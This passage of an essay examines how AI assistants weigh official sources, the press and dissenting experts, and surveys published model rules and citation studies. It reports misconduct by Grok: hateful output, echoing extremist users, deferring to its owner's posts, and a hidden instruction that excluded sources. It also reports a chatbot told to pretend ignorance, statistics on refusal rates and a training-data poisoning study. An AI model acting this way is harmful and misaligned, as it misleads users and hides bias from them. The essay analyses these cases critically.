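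The Pentagon's UFO office, AARO, interviewed about 30 people with similar stories for its *Report on the Historical Record of U.S. Government Involvement* (2024). None had first-hand knowledge of the hidden programmes they described, and many had mistaken real classified projects for work on alien technology. One said a former officer had described touching an alien spacecraft. The officer denied it, but recalled once touching an F-117 stealth fighter. A supposed spacecraft fragment was an ordinary alloy, mostly magnesium, zinc and bismuth. AARO attributes the modern story largely to circular reporting among a group who have worked on UFO projects since at least 2009. If that is right, Grusch's 40 witnesses may amount to very few independent sources, as the Iraqi defectors did.

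AARO belongs to the department that Grusch accused, so its denial alone deserves little weight. It also never heard his evidence directly. A January 2024 memo, *All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office Invitations to Interview Mr. David Grusch*, records several failed attempts to interview him. But AARO's report gives specific explanations that named people and physical tests could contradict. It also includes the awkward admission that in 2021 officials expanded a secret intelligence programme to cover the reverse-engineering of UFOs, without sufficient justification, and that the programme closed without recovering one. An honest witness could have seen genuine paperwork for such a programme and drawn the wrong conclusion.

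Grusch's claims have since become more elaborate, without better evidence. *UFO Whistleblower Claims US Forces Had a Deadly Shootout* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that he told the podcaster Joe Rogan in September 2026 that US forces had shot seven-foot reptilian beings after a crash, though he said he had not seen them himself. The government began releasing its UFO files in May 2026. *The Pentagon has now released five batches of UAP files* (Brown, 2026) notes that AARO still had no verifiable evidence of extraterrestrial beings or technology, although hundreds of sightings remained unexplained. *New UFO files show Pentagon contractor planned underground vault* (CBS News, 2026) reports that a further release in November included a contractor's plan for an underground vault to hold "exotic material or tissue". The plan was for material the contractor still hoped to find.

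An assistant should therefore tell a user that Grusch may be sincere but that his central claim is very unlikely to be true. A first-hand witness with records, or material that independent laboratories could examine, would be a good reason to reconsider.

### What investigative reporters add

Investigative reporters seldom witness the wrongdoing they describe. They make their sources' accounts more credible by checking them, and careful reporters explain how they did so. Carreyrou interviewed several former Theranos employees, then found doctors and patients who had received doubtful results. He also had his own blood tested by Theranos and by a conventional laboratory, and the results differed. That difference was evidence that did not depend on the employees, who could have shared a grudge.

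In November 2014 Rolling Stone published *A Rape on Campus*, about an alleged gang rape at a University of Virginia fraternity. It relied almost entirely on one student's account. The article quoted three friends who had met the student that night, but the reporter had not spoken to them, and they later contradicted the article. In April 2015 the magazine retracted the article and published a review by Columbia Journalism School, which found that ordinary checks would probably have exposed the problems.

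One of those checks was the right of reply, which means putting specific allegations to the accused before publication. This is partly for fairness, but it also tests the story. Rolling Stone asked the fraternity for comment without giving it the main details. If the fraternity had been told the alleged date, it could have objected that it held no party that night. Carreyrou did send Theranos detailed questions, and when he asked whether it ran tests on other companies' machines, its representatives invoked trade secrets. An evasive answer to a precise question is some evidence for the allegation, but a refusal to comment on a vague question is almost no evidence.

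Publishing the documents lets strangers check them. In September 2004, CBS broadcast memos that criticised George W. Bush's service in the National Guard and put copies online. Within hours, readers objected that the typography looked like that of a modern word processor. Twelve days after the broadcast, CBS admitted that it could not authenticate the memos. If CBS had only described the memos, the mistake might have gone unnoticed for years.

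A record of corrections is a good sign, because it shows that an outlet responds to evidence, but a lack of corrections doesn't show accuracy. The journalism researcher Scott Maier asked people who had appeared in stories in ten American newspapers to check those stories for errors. The papers had corrected fewer than 2% of the stories in which these people found factual mistakes. Some of the alleged mistakes were surely trivial or debatable, but an assistant still can't infer from an uncorrected article that nobody found anything wrong with it.

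Anonymous sourcing makes the likelihood ratio much harder to estimate, because the reader cannot tell what the source could have seen, whether the source has a grudge, or whether two sources are repeating the same information. The reporting on Havana syndrome cited three people from different agencies about the purchase of a microwave weapon, but all three could have read the same internal report. An assistant should count unnamed sources separately only if the article explains how each one knows. Otherwise the weight depends mainly on the outlet's record and what the reporter confirmed by other means. Rosendorff was anonymous in 2015, but inspectors soon confirmed that the laboratory had serious problems, and he later testified under his own name at Holmes's trial.

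The accuracy of investigative stories is harder to measure than their importance. When Dyck and colleagues weighted frauds by the size of the resulting fines and settlements, the share that journalists had exposed rose from 13% to 24%. Some of these stories may have started with an employee's tip that the researchers could not detect. They also found that journalists who broke a fraud story were more likely than comparable colleagues to move to a better job. That prospect gives reporters a reason to investigate large companies, but it could also tempt them to publish too early.

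### Goldman's five tests for experts

Readers can find out whether a reporter contacted the accused, but most of them can't tell whether a virologist's argument is sound. The philosopher Alvin Goldman considered this problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), which asks how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. Goldman identified five kinds of evidence:

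1. **The arguments.** A novice may not understand the technical premises, but can notice that one expert answers the other's objections and the other does not. Goldman warns that a quick, fluent debater may simply be good at debating.
2. **Agreement.** The novice can ask how many other experts take each side.
3. **Appraisals by others.** These include degrees, posts and prizes, which record what people who could judge the expert's competence thought of it.
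4. **Interests and biases.** An expert may have money or a reputation at stake.
5. **Track record.** Goldman thinks this may be the novice's best evidence, because claims that need expertise to make can become easy to check later. Few people can calculate the date of an eclipse, but anyone can look at the sky on the day.

An AI assistant can follow technical arguments in many fields better than Goldman's novice can, so it can use his first test more directly than most of its users can. But the user then has to decide whether to trust the assistant as a third expert in the dispute. The assistant is also not independent, because it learned the subject largely from papers that the majority wrote.

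### Whether the number of experts counts

Goldman argues that a large number of believers is evidence only if they are at least partly independent. If a guru's followers accept whatever he says, their agreement adds no evidence beyond his word, just as ten websites that copy one post add nothing to it.

David Coady, also a philosopher, replied in *When Experts Disagree* (2006) that the principle is not true in general, because people who defer completely on a question may still have chosen carefully whom to defer to. Suppose nine family doctors can't judge a dispute between two cardiologists, but each has seen how both cardiologists' patients fare. If each doctor has a 60% chance of backing the more reliable cardiologist, each choice favours the one chosen by a ratio of 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. If seven back one cardiologist and two back the other, the combined ratio favouring the first is 1.5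 to the fifth power, or about 7.6. That is useful evidence, even though none of the nine has examined the dispute.

Coady accepts that relying on how many experts agree can fail, and uses the economic theory of information cascades to explain how. Suppose the nine doctors choose a cardiologist one after another and can see the earlier choices. Once the first two have picked the same cardiologist, the third has reason to follow them even if their own impression differs, and so does everyone after that. The agreement of all nine then has a likelihood ratio of only 2.25, compared with 38 if they had judged separately.

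Coady is right in principle, but how much his point matters depends on the followers. Scientists who build their experiments on another laboratory's finding will waste years if it is wrong, so their decision to rely on it is some evidence that it is right. People who follow a dissenter because they like the conclusion are more like the followers in Goldman's guru case, and a news site that reprints a press release has hardly made a choice.

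### Barry Marshall and Peter Duesberg

In the early 1980s most doctors blamed stomach and duodenal ulcers on excess acid, often linked to stress. Barry Marshall and the pathologist Robin Warren, working in Perth, Australia, thought that a bacterium now called *Helicobacter pylori* was responsible. In 1987 Peter Duesberg, a molecular biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that HIV was harmless and did not cause AIDS, which he came to blame on recreational drugs and on the antiviral drug AZT. Goldman's tests would have given these results at the time:

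| Test | Marshall, 1984 | Duesberg, 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | The bacterium was present in nearly all the ulcer patients studied | HIV seemed to infect too few cells to do such damage |
| Agreement | Few specialists | Few specialists |
| Appraisals | A young hospital doctor | A professor and member of the National Academy of Sciences |
| Interests | No obvious financial stake | No obvious financial stake |
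| Track record | Very short | Had helped identify the first known cancer gene in a virus |

Duesberg did better on credentials and track record, and no worse on agreement or interests. A novice relying on those four tests would have trusted the wrong dissenter.

Experiments and patient data showed which of them was right. Marshall drank a culture of the bacterium in 1984, but he developed an inflamed stomach rather than an ulcer, so this proved less than is often claimed. A double-blind trial that he and his colleagues published in The Lancet in 1988 was much stronger evidence. During the trial's one-year follow-up, ulcers returned in 84% of patients who still had the bacterium and 21% of those who no longer had it. Other laboratories had already found the same organism in their patients. A panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics in 1994, and Marshall and Warren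 won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

Duesberg's theory implied that otherwise similar people with haemophilia would die at similar rates with or without HIV. In 1995, Sarah Darby and colleagues checked this in British patients, many of whom had been infected by contaminated clotting products. Among those with severe haemophilia, the yearly death rate stayed at 8 per 1,000 in the uninfected but reached 81 per 1,000 in the infected. Combinations of antiviral drugs then cut AIDS deaths sharply from 1996, which is hard to explain if such drugs cause the disease. Duesberg did not give up the theory. President Thabo Mbeki of South Africa invited him onto an advisory panel in 2000, and Harvard researchers later estimated that the government's delay in providing antiviral drugs led to more than 330,000 deaths.

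An assistant in 1984 should have called Marshall's idea unproven but worth testing. After the 1988 trial it should have called it probably right, at least for recurring duodenal ulcers, six years before the official recommendation. If it had waited for the recommendation, many patients would have missed a cure. Duesberg's idea conflicted with much of what was already known in 1987, so the assistant should have given it a low probability then and a far lower one after 1995.

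### The dissenters nobody remembers

Defenders of a dissenting expert often cite Marshall or Galileo. These examples are real, but they come from a biased sample. Suppose that 1,000 scientists reject their field's main view and 20 of them turn out to be right. If the public remembers all 20, but only 10 of the 980 who were wrong, then two thirds of the dissenters it remembers were right, although the true rate is 2%. These numbers are invented, since nobody has a full list of failed dissenters, but the bias is real, because textbooks and films retell the stories of dissenters who were right, while most mistaken theories are forgotten. A language model that learns from those books and films could pick up the same bias.

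Hostility from colleagues doesn't help to tell dissenters who are right from those who are wrong. An Australian medical society refused Marshall, who was right, a place on its conference programme in 1983, and Duesberg, who was wrong, lost his main federal research grant. Experts reject wrong ideas at least as readily as right ones, so rejection probably doesn't make a dissenter more likely to be right. It is better to ask what the dissenter predicted that the majority did not, and whether anyone else has confirmed it.

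### Whether careers and funding suppress dissent

The forgotten dissenters may also include some who were right but gave up. Scientists depend on their peers for grants, publication and promotion, so someone who doubts the majority view has good reason to keep quiet. The apparent consensus would then be larger than the real one, and its members less independent than they look. Scientists on both sides of the dispute over whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory have complained of this pressure.

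Evidence supports at least part of the argument. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Pierre Azoulay and colleagues examined the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. After a scientist's death, the number of papers in the field by people who had not collaborated with them rose by about 8%, and these papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. The study found little sign that the eminent scientists had personally blocked newcomers by controlling grants or journals, so outsiders may have been reluctant to challenge them. In an experiment at a medical school, Kevin Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel research proposals. Katalin Karikó, whose work on messenger RNA led to the main COVID-19 vaccines and a Nobel Prize, could not get grants for it in the 1990s, and her university demoted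 her.

If fear keeps doubters silent, the evidence for the majority view is weaker, but there is no more evidence for any particular alternative. An assistant should give agreement less weight, but Duesberg's predictions about haemophilia would still have failed. Scientists can also gain by overturning an accepted view, and anyone who had proved that HIV was harmless would have become famous. Suppression is most plausible where one agency controls both the money and the data, because a doubter can't test the official view without that agency's permission.

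The share of doubters who stay silent also matters. Suppose 95 of 100 specialists support a view in public and five oppose it. If half of all doubters hide their doubts out of fear, there are ten doubters, and the view still has 90% support. The specialists would be evenly split only if nine in ten doubters hid their doubts. An anonymous survey could reveal such a split, so an assistant should give it more weight than the number of signatures on an open letter.

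## What companies and governments have written down

AI companies and governments have published rules for assistants, but these are much less detailed than Goldman's five tests for judging experts. Most require a model to be truthful and neutral but don't specify which sources it should trust. Their wording affects whether a model may contradict a government agency and who may change the rules.

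### OpenAI's Model Spec

The latest version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rulebook for its models, came out on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents it as a reorganisation around five values. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, lists them as faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The model can take a side when asked, but should otherwise approach questions objectively. It should not guess which view a user would like and adopt it, according to 林 (2026), in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*.

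Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the old one and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. The version of 27 October 2025 is therefore still a fair guide to how OpenAI wants its models to treat sources, though it has since revised some of the wording. For example, on 18 August 2026 OpenAI clarified what a model should do with false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

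In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells the model to answer factual questions with "evidence-based information from reliable sources" and to emphasise "positions with the strongest scientific support". If a topic has several perspectives, the model should describe the significant ones and give each attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support".

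Evidence and acceptance usually go together, but a dissenting expert who is right can have one without the other. After Barry Marshall's 1988 trial, the bacterial theory of ulcers had strong evidence but little acceptance. A model would have given the theory most of its answer if it weighted views by evidence, but only a sentence if it weighted them by acceptance. OpenAI does not say which counts for more, and the phrase "scientific support" could mean support from experiments or from scientists. The rule also does not specify what makes a source reliable, or whether a government agency automatically qualifies.

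The Spec's examples are more informative. In one, a user asks why a company called Acme wants to buy another firm. In the good answer, the assistant passes on what news reports suggest and adds that neither company has confirmed it. OpenAI marks an answer as a violation if it dismisses everything as speculation because Acme never gave an official reason. A model that learned from this example would tell a user what reporters had found about Havana syndrome even if the CIA had not yet agreed.

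Another example shows how easily a conflict between sources can go unnoticed. A user asks for the population of Paraguay. OpenAI approves an answer of about 6.97 million, dated January 2025, which the website Worldometer derived from United Nations data. It rejects an answer of 6.11 million, from the 2022 national census, as probably out of date. But a population can hardly grow by 14% in a little over two years, so most of the gap must come from a disagreement between the census and the UN estimates. Either figure might be closer to the truth. An answer that gave only the newer one would hide the disagreement from the user.

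OpenAI wants its model to be clear but not pushy about conspiracy claims. If a user says the Earth is flat, the model should say that scientists agree it is roughly a sphere, and respond to any arguments the user offers. If the user insists without offering any, OpenAI approves of the model replying that it is "not here to persuade you". OpenAI also treats refusing to discuss a polarising subject as pushing an agenda, because refusing "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". The factual content of an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question, so someone who starts by saying that the CIA always lies should get the same evidence as someone who does not.

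Unless the user or developer asks for figures, the model should avoid percentages and express uncertainty in phrases such as "I think" or "it might be". People may find these phrases more natural, but "it might be" could mean 30% or 60%, which is too vague for readers who differ on how likely a claim must be before they accept it.

### Who can switch objectivity off

OpenAI gives each rule a level of authority. The highest level is root, followed by system, developer, user and guideline. A developer is anyone who builds a product on OpenAI's models. Nobody can override a root rule in a conversation. Objectivity is a user-level default, so users and developers can override it, but only with an explicit instruction. A hint is enough to override a guideline, such as the one against swearing.

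OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (25 March 2026) describes truthfulness and objectivity as anchors that should not "quietly drift based on vibes". If a user wants a different factual stance, an explicit instruction keeps the change transparent. So a user who distrusts health agencies can ask for an answer that leaves those agencies out, but the model should not start omitting them because the user sounds suspicious.

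The change is visible only to whoever asked for it. In one of the Spec's examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, the approved answer begins with "No". OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. A campaign group could likewise build an assistant that favours the group's own reports, although OpenAI's usage policies forbid some kinds of deception.

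OpenAI makes a stronger promise for its own products, including ChatGPT. In the March 2026 post, it commits never to use system messages (its own version of the system prompt) to "intentionally compromise objectivity" in them. Mowshowitz found the Spec's red-line principles, which contain this commitment, unchanged in October 2026.

The promise is valuable because a system message is the quickest way to bias a model's answers, but it does not cover bias that the model picked up in training or that OpenAI introduced by accident. The 2025 text also rules out local customisation except for "legal compliance", so a government could presumably change what ChatGPT says in its country by passing a law. OpenAI commits to being open about significant changes that it makes because of local laws.

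OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. That criticism also applies to weighing sources. A model and the public would learn more from an example in which an agency, a newspaper and an insider contradict one another than from another statement in favour of honesty.

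### Claude's constitution and its search instructions

Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic answers the question that the Model Spec leaves open. It asks Claude to match its confidence to the evidence and sound reasoning, even where this conflicts with the positions of "official scientific or government bodies". Anthropic also writes that truth-seeking can take courage, and gives disagreeing with experts as an example.

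The permission is narrower than it may sound, because an agency's position is evidence, often strong evidence, and a model that weighs it properly will agree with health agencies on most questions. The permission matters when the agency would be about equally likely to make its statement whether it was true or false, or when someone else has better data. In Flint, it would have allowed Claude to tell a parent that a federal employee's memo and an independent test outweighed the state's reassurances.

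Critics can fairly object that Anthropic's rule relies heavily on the model's judgment. Peter Duesberg also thought he was following the evidence against official bodies, and he knew far more virology than most of his readers. A model that overrates clever arguments would make the same mistake in millions of conversations. A model that always deferred to the agencies would at least make only their mistakes, and people could hold the agencies responsible. The case for the rule is that a model told to defer would have to state things more confidently than the evidence allows, and users could not detect this. Which policy does less harm depends on how often models judge well when they depart from the official view.

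Anthropic's constitution for Claude compares its role on contested questions to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people across political divides and keeps personal opinions out of the work. By default, Claude should offer balanced information and use neutral terms. It should be reticent on questions where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. But the constitution does not permit "false balance", and where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly.

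This distinction works well for abortion and for the shape of the Earth. It is less helpful for Havana syndrome, where people disagree about whether the evidence is ambiguous. Claude would have to assess the evidence before deciding whether to be reticent.

Companies that build on Claude can change some of these defaults, for instance by asking for one-sided arguments in a debate-practice app, but the constitution does not let them have Claude sincerely tell users things it believes to be false. OpenAI's 2025 Spec is more permissive. In one of its examples, a developer does not want users to know which model a chatbot runs on, and the approved reply has the chatbot pretend not to know.

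Anthropic also publishes the main system prompts for its Claude apps, but the prompts it published for Claude 4 in May 2025 left out the instructions for web search. The programmer Simon Willison drew attention to a leaked copy of the missing instructions. They told Claude to favour original sources, such as "company blogs, peer-reviewed papers, gov sites, SEC", over aggregators and secondary sources, and to skip low-quality sources such as forums unless they were specifically relevant.

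Preferring originals makes a model less likely to count copies as separate sources, but an original source isn't necessarily reliable. A company's blog is the best evidence of what the company claims, but it may be poor evidence of whether the claim is true, as Theranos's website was. The advice about forums would also have had a drawback in 2004, when one of the first people to question the typography of CBS's memos about George W. Bush did so on a forum.

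In a later copy that users extracted, Anthropic tells Claude to generally believe search results, even surprising ones, but to be sceptical on topics that attract conspiracy theories or heavy search-engine optimisation. Because the rule singles out subjects rather than sources, a fair reading is that it calls for more care with everything written on such a subject, including denials of a conspiracy theory.

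### The Grok prompts

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, wrote more pointed instructions about sources than its rivals did. It put them in the system prompt of its chatbot Grok, where it could change them overnight.

In February 2025, users asked Grok 3 who spread the most misinformation on X, the social network that Musk owns. Grok's displayed reasoning cited an instruction to ignore all sources that mention Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation, which is strong evidence that the instruction affected its answers. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee who had come from OpenAI had added the instruction without asking anyone, and xAI removed it. The rule was unusually bad because it excluded sources based on their conclusion, so no amount of evidence against either man could have changed the answer.

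On 14 May 2025, Grok began inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt and started publishing its prompts on the software site GitHub. The published prompts included instructions to be extremely sceptical and not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". In the same week, Grok wrote in a reply to a user that it was sceptical of the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust.

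The timing is the only evidence linking the instruction to Grok's Holocaust reply. Grok's account attributed that reply, too, to the unauthorised change. The instruction not to defer blindly seems reasonable, but it included no guidance on how to judge a claim. Historians base the figure of six million Jews murdered on censuses, deportation lists and the Nazis' own records, so a sceptic who checked that evidence would have accepted the figure.

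On 6 July 2025, xAI added two instructions to Grok's prompt. One was to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", with no need to repeat this to the user. The other was not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Two days later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in a series of antisemitic posts. xAI deleted posts and removed the instruction about politically incorrect claims.

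Many commentators blamed that line. On 12 July, xAI instead blamed a separate update, which it said had been active for 16 hours and had brought back old instructions. These told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. When users posted extremist material, Grok matched it. xAI said it had found the responsible lines by experiment.

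xAI had an obvious interest in blaming a technical accident, but its account is specific and fits the fact that the worst replies came in threads with extremist posts. The lines of 6 July were also in the prompt of Grok 4, which xAI launched on 9 July, and that model did not produce nearly as many antisemitic posts. This comparison is weak because Grok 4 was a different model. The evidence that any instruction about the media caused the posts is poor, but there is much better evidence that the instruction to mirror users' tone did.

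When users asked Grok 4 for its opinion on the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject before answering. Willison examined the prompt and found no instruction to do this. xAI explained on 15 July that the model had reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, so it looked up what xAI or Musk had said in order to match the company. Grok 4 had also been answering "Hitler" when users asked for its surname, because its searches found the news and jokes about the earlier posts. xAI then added an instruction that answers must come from independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

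The New York Times tested how Grok's answers changed using 41 political questions written by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. By 11 July, the answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues. The results suggest that xAI's changes altered Grok's politics, though not always in the same direction. They do not show how much of the shift came from the line about media bias, since xAI changed other instructions in the same weeks. They also measure political lean, not accuracy or how much weight Grok gave to newspapers.

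The Grok 4 prompt that xAI published after these repairs still told Grok to assume media bias and to find diverse sources representing all parties. A generous reader could take the assumption to mean only that opinion columns are opinions, but the prompt made no similar assumption about politicians, companies or posts on X, which also have biases. Grok did not have to mention the assumption, so a user would have to look up the prompt on GitHub to learn that the assumption had shaped the answer.

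### Google, Meta and Microsoft

Google's policy guidelines for its Gemini app, as available in 2025, prohibit harmful inaccuracies such as medical information that conflicts with "established scientific or medical consensus". On political topics, Gemini should present several points of view unless the user asks for a particular one. The medical rule gives more weight to consensus than Anthropic's does. Taken literally, it would have stopped Gemini from recommending antibiotics for ulcers until the consensus changed, although the rule also mentions evidence-based medical practice, which might have allowed the recommendation sooner.

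Google has published far more about its search engine. In guidelines last revised in September 2025, it tells the people who rate search results to assess a page's experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trust, and to give very low ratings to harmful pages that contradict well-established expert consensus. Google says these ratings do not directly change a page's rank, but it uses them to judge whether its ranking works. Gemini and Google's AI summaries draw on search, so readers can probably learn more about which sources reach the model from these guidelines than from anything Google has written about Gemini.

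Meta has published less about sources. When it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it said that leading models had leaned left on debated political and social topics, and that it wanted Llama to present both sides of a contentious issue. It reported that Llama's refusal rate on such topics had fallen from 7% to below 2%. These aims concern tone and willingness to answer, and don't cover how to judge which side has better evidence.

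In August 2025, Reuters obtained Meta's internal standards for its chatbots, which Meta confirmed were authentic. One example allowed a chatbot to tell someone that doctors typically treat advanced colon cancer by poking the stomach with healing crystals. The document explained that this was obviously wrong but permitted, because there was "no policy requirement for information to be accurate". These standards therefore did not require a chatbot to favor mainstream medicine over alternative treatments. They defined what a chatbot was allowed to say, so the example does not mean that Meta wanted such answers.

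Microsoft published its own AI rulebook in September 2026, as Constantin mentions. In an earlier account of the chatbot in its Bing search engine, Microsoft said it aimed to base answers on high-ranking web content, so how the chatbot weighs sources depends mostly on Bing's ranking. Microsoft tells website owners that it ranks pages partly by the reputation of the author or site and by whether an article refers to its data sources. By those criteria, a state agency's page about Flint would probably have ranked above a resident's post about brown water, even in the summer when the resident was right.

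### The US rules for government purchases

The US government has set conditions for the AI models that federal agencies buy, but it has not told companies how their public assistants should weigh sources. President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed on 23 July 2025, sets out two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty where "reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The second, "ideological neutrality", bars a model from manipulating answers in favour of ideological dogmas. It also bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

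Neither principle ranks sources, and the first could have come from the Model Spec. The dispute is about the second, neutrality. The only dogma the order names is diversity, equity and inclusion, which it describes as including "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". Social scientists study both, and they disagree about how much each explains. A supplier could reasonably worry that an accurate summary of this research would look biased to the customer. Supporters of the order reply that it responded to a real failure. In 2024, Google's image generator drew America's founders and Vikings as people of other races, because Google had tuned it for diversity without excluding historical subjects. Both principles forbid letting an ideological preference override the historical record in this way.

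The White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order in a memorandum of 11 December 2025. Agencies must write the two principles into contracts for language models. They must also obtain basic documents from the supplier, including its acceptable-use policy and a description of the model, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. They can ask for more detail about how the company trained and tested the model, but the memorandum discourages them from demanding sensitive material such as the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned). Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures.

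This approach avoids an official list of correct answers, and the order says the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. Its weak point is enforcement. If an agency ends a contract because the supplier failed to comply, the supplier must pay for removing the model, yet the agency that judges whether an answer is truthful may also be the official source that the answer contradicts. For example, an intelligence agency that used an assistant in 2025 could have judged a sympathetic summary of the Havana reporting to be a failure of truth-seeking, and the House Intelligence Committee could have said the same of a dismissive one. Since companies often sell similar models to the government and the public, caution about the government's reaction could also affect the answers the public gets.

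### China's content rules

China regulates what public chatbots may say. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in July 2023, and the measures took effect on 15 August. Services for the public in mainland China must uphold "core socialist values". They must not produce false and harmful information, or content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, damages the country's image or undermines national unity. The measures also require providers to take effective steps to make answers more accurate and reliable.

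The measures do not specify what should happen if an accurate answer damages the country's image, but the tests companies must run make the priority fairly clear. Under a technical document of February 2024, a company needs a bank of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those it is tested on. The company also needs a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects including China's political system, history and heroes, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those tested. A company therefore cannot comply by having its model avoid politics altogether, and the model's answers must also pass a content check. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 built on this document.

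Of the rules covered here, China's also come closest to an official ranking of the press. Regulations in force since January 2023 forbid using synthetic media tools to make fake news. Anyone who republishes news made with these tools must take it from outlets on the government's list of approved sources. The 2021 edition of that list left out Caixin, a magazine known for its investigative reporting.

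The best argument for these rules is that rumours can cause panic or violence, and that licensed outlets can be held accountable for their errors. But an outlet that would lose its licence for contradicting an official account will repeat that account even if it is false, so its agreement is almost no evidence that the government is right.

OpenAI's 2025 Spec and the Chinese rules conflict over the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. OpenAI lists two wrong answers to a question about what happened there, a refusal and a pleasant history of the square that omits the killings. A Chinese company whose chatbot gave OpenAI's preferred answer would risk its permission to operate.

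The table sets out the main texts by how they treat official sources, the press and dissent.

| Text and date | Official sources | The press | Dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Spec, October 2025 (objectivity still the default in October 2026) | No special status; prefer "reliable sources" | May report what news outlets suggest without official confirmation | Attention in proportion to acceptance and evidence |
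| Claude's constitution, January 2026 | Evidence can override them | No general ranking; be sceptical of unreliable websites | Claude may disagree with experts; no false balance |
| Grok 4 prompt, July 2025 | No special status | Assume its subjective viewpoints are biased | Seek sources representing all parties |
| Gemini guidelines, as of 2025 | No general rule; follow medical consensus | No general rule | Several views on politics; no harmful departures from medical consensus |
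| US order and guidance, July and December 2025 | No stated duty to defer, but agencies judge compliance | No rule | Acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information conflicts |
| China's measures and related rules, 2023 to 2025 | Answers must not undermine the state | Republished AI-made news must come from approved outlets | Prohibited where it challenges the political system or national unity |

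## What models do when sources conflict

Few of the published rules specify how much more weight a model should give a health agency than a newspaper, or a newspaper than a former employee. Researchers have studied how models weigh these sources in practice by counting the sources that assistants cite, and by giving models conflicting accounts to see which one their answers follow.

### Where unwritten weights come from

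Developers filter the text they collect for training, removing spam, duplicates and pages that look poorly written. An official leaflet on tap water is more likely to pass these filters than a resident's angry post about brown water, whichever is right. Researchers at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, found that corrupting as little as 0.001% of a model's training data with medical misinformation significantly raised the risk of medical harm. That is a good reason to filter strictly, but a filter strict enough to catch so little text would probably also remove some accurate writing by dissenting experts.

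A model may repeat what a newspaper reported in its training text without telling the user where the information came from. Bridgman and Owen (2026), in *AI News Audit*, asked models from four companies about 2,267 Canadian news stories with web search turned off. When a story was old enough to be in the training text, 74% of responses contained at least part of it, and 92% of those responses named no source. With search turned on, the models named a Canadian source in 28% of responses. That rose to between 74% (Grok) and 97% (Claude) when the researchers asked for sources.

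Raters' preferences could also lead models to favour some sources over others. The closest evidence comes from a public website where visitors compare two AI answers and vote for the better one. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analysed 1,534 of these comparisons in which both answers cited news. Neither the political lean nor the quality of the cited outlets had a significant effect on the votes, but visitors preferred longer answers. These visitors were volunteers, and companies' own raters may be told to check sources. If they don't check, their ratings will reward length and do little to train a model to favour one outlet over another.

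Search ranking has a larger measured effect. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) compares Google's ordinary results with Google's AI summaries and OpenAI's search tool, Search GPT. Wikipedia appeared in the ordinary results for 81% of queries, but the AI summaries cited it for only 28% and Search GPT for 49%. Encyclopaedias and other reference works made up 27% of Search GPT's sources and roughly 10% of those in either Google system. Search GPT cited a median of three sources, so users will usually not see a page that ranks tenth.

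Publishers can also keep their work out of an assistant's answers. Many block the programs that AI companies use to collect web pages, while others sell access. For *Revealed* (2026), the British think tank IPPR put 100 news queries to four AI tools. ChatGPT and Gemini never cited the BBC, the UK's most widely used and trusted news outlet. It appeared in 36% of Perplexity's answers and 52.5% of Google's AI summaries. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, found a similar split across 12,600 responses from six chatbots. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its responses, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none.

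The BBC has tried to stop AI companies from using its work, and Stanford HAI thinks the differences almost certainly reflect, at least in part, which companies comply. City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources* quotes OpenAI as saying it respects the BBC's choice. So ChatGPT was in effect giving the BBC no weight, for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. The same can happen to public broadcasters elsewhere. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) examined 287 answers that an Icelandic service produced by searching the web. None cited RÚV, the state-funded broadcaster and Iceland's most widely used news source.

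The effect of licensing deals is harder to isolate. The Guardian, which has such a deal, was a source for 58% of ChatGPT's answers in IPPR's test, compared with 4% for the Telegraph, 1% for the Sun and none for the Daily Mail. But the Guardian is also free to read, and it came top on Gemini too, at 53%. To measure the deal's effect, researchers would need to compare ChatGPT's citations before and after the Guardian signed it.

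### News citations in AI search

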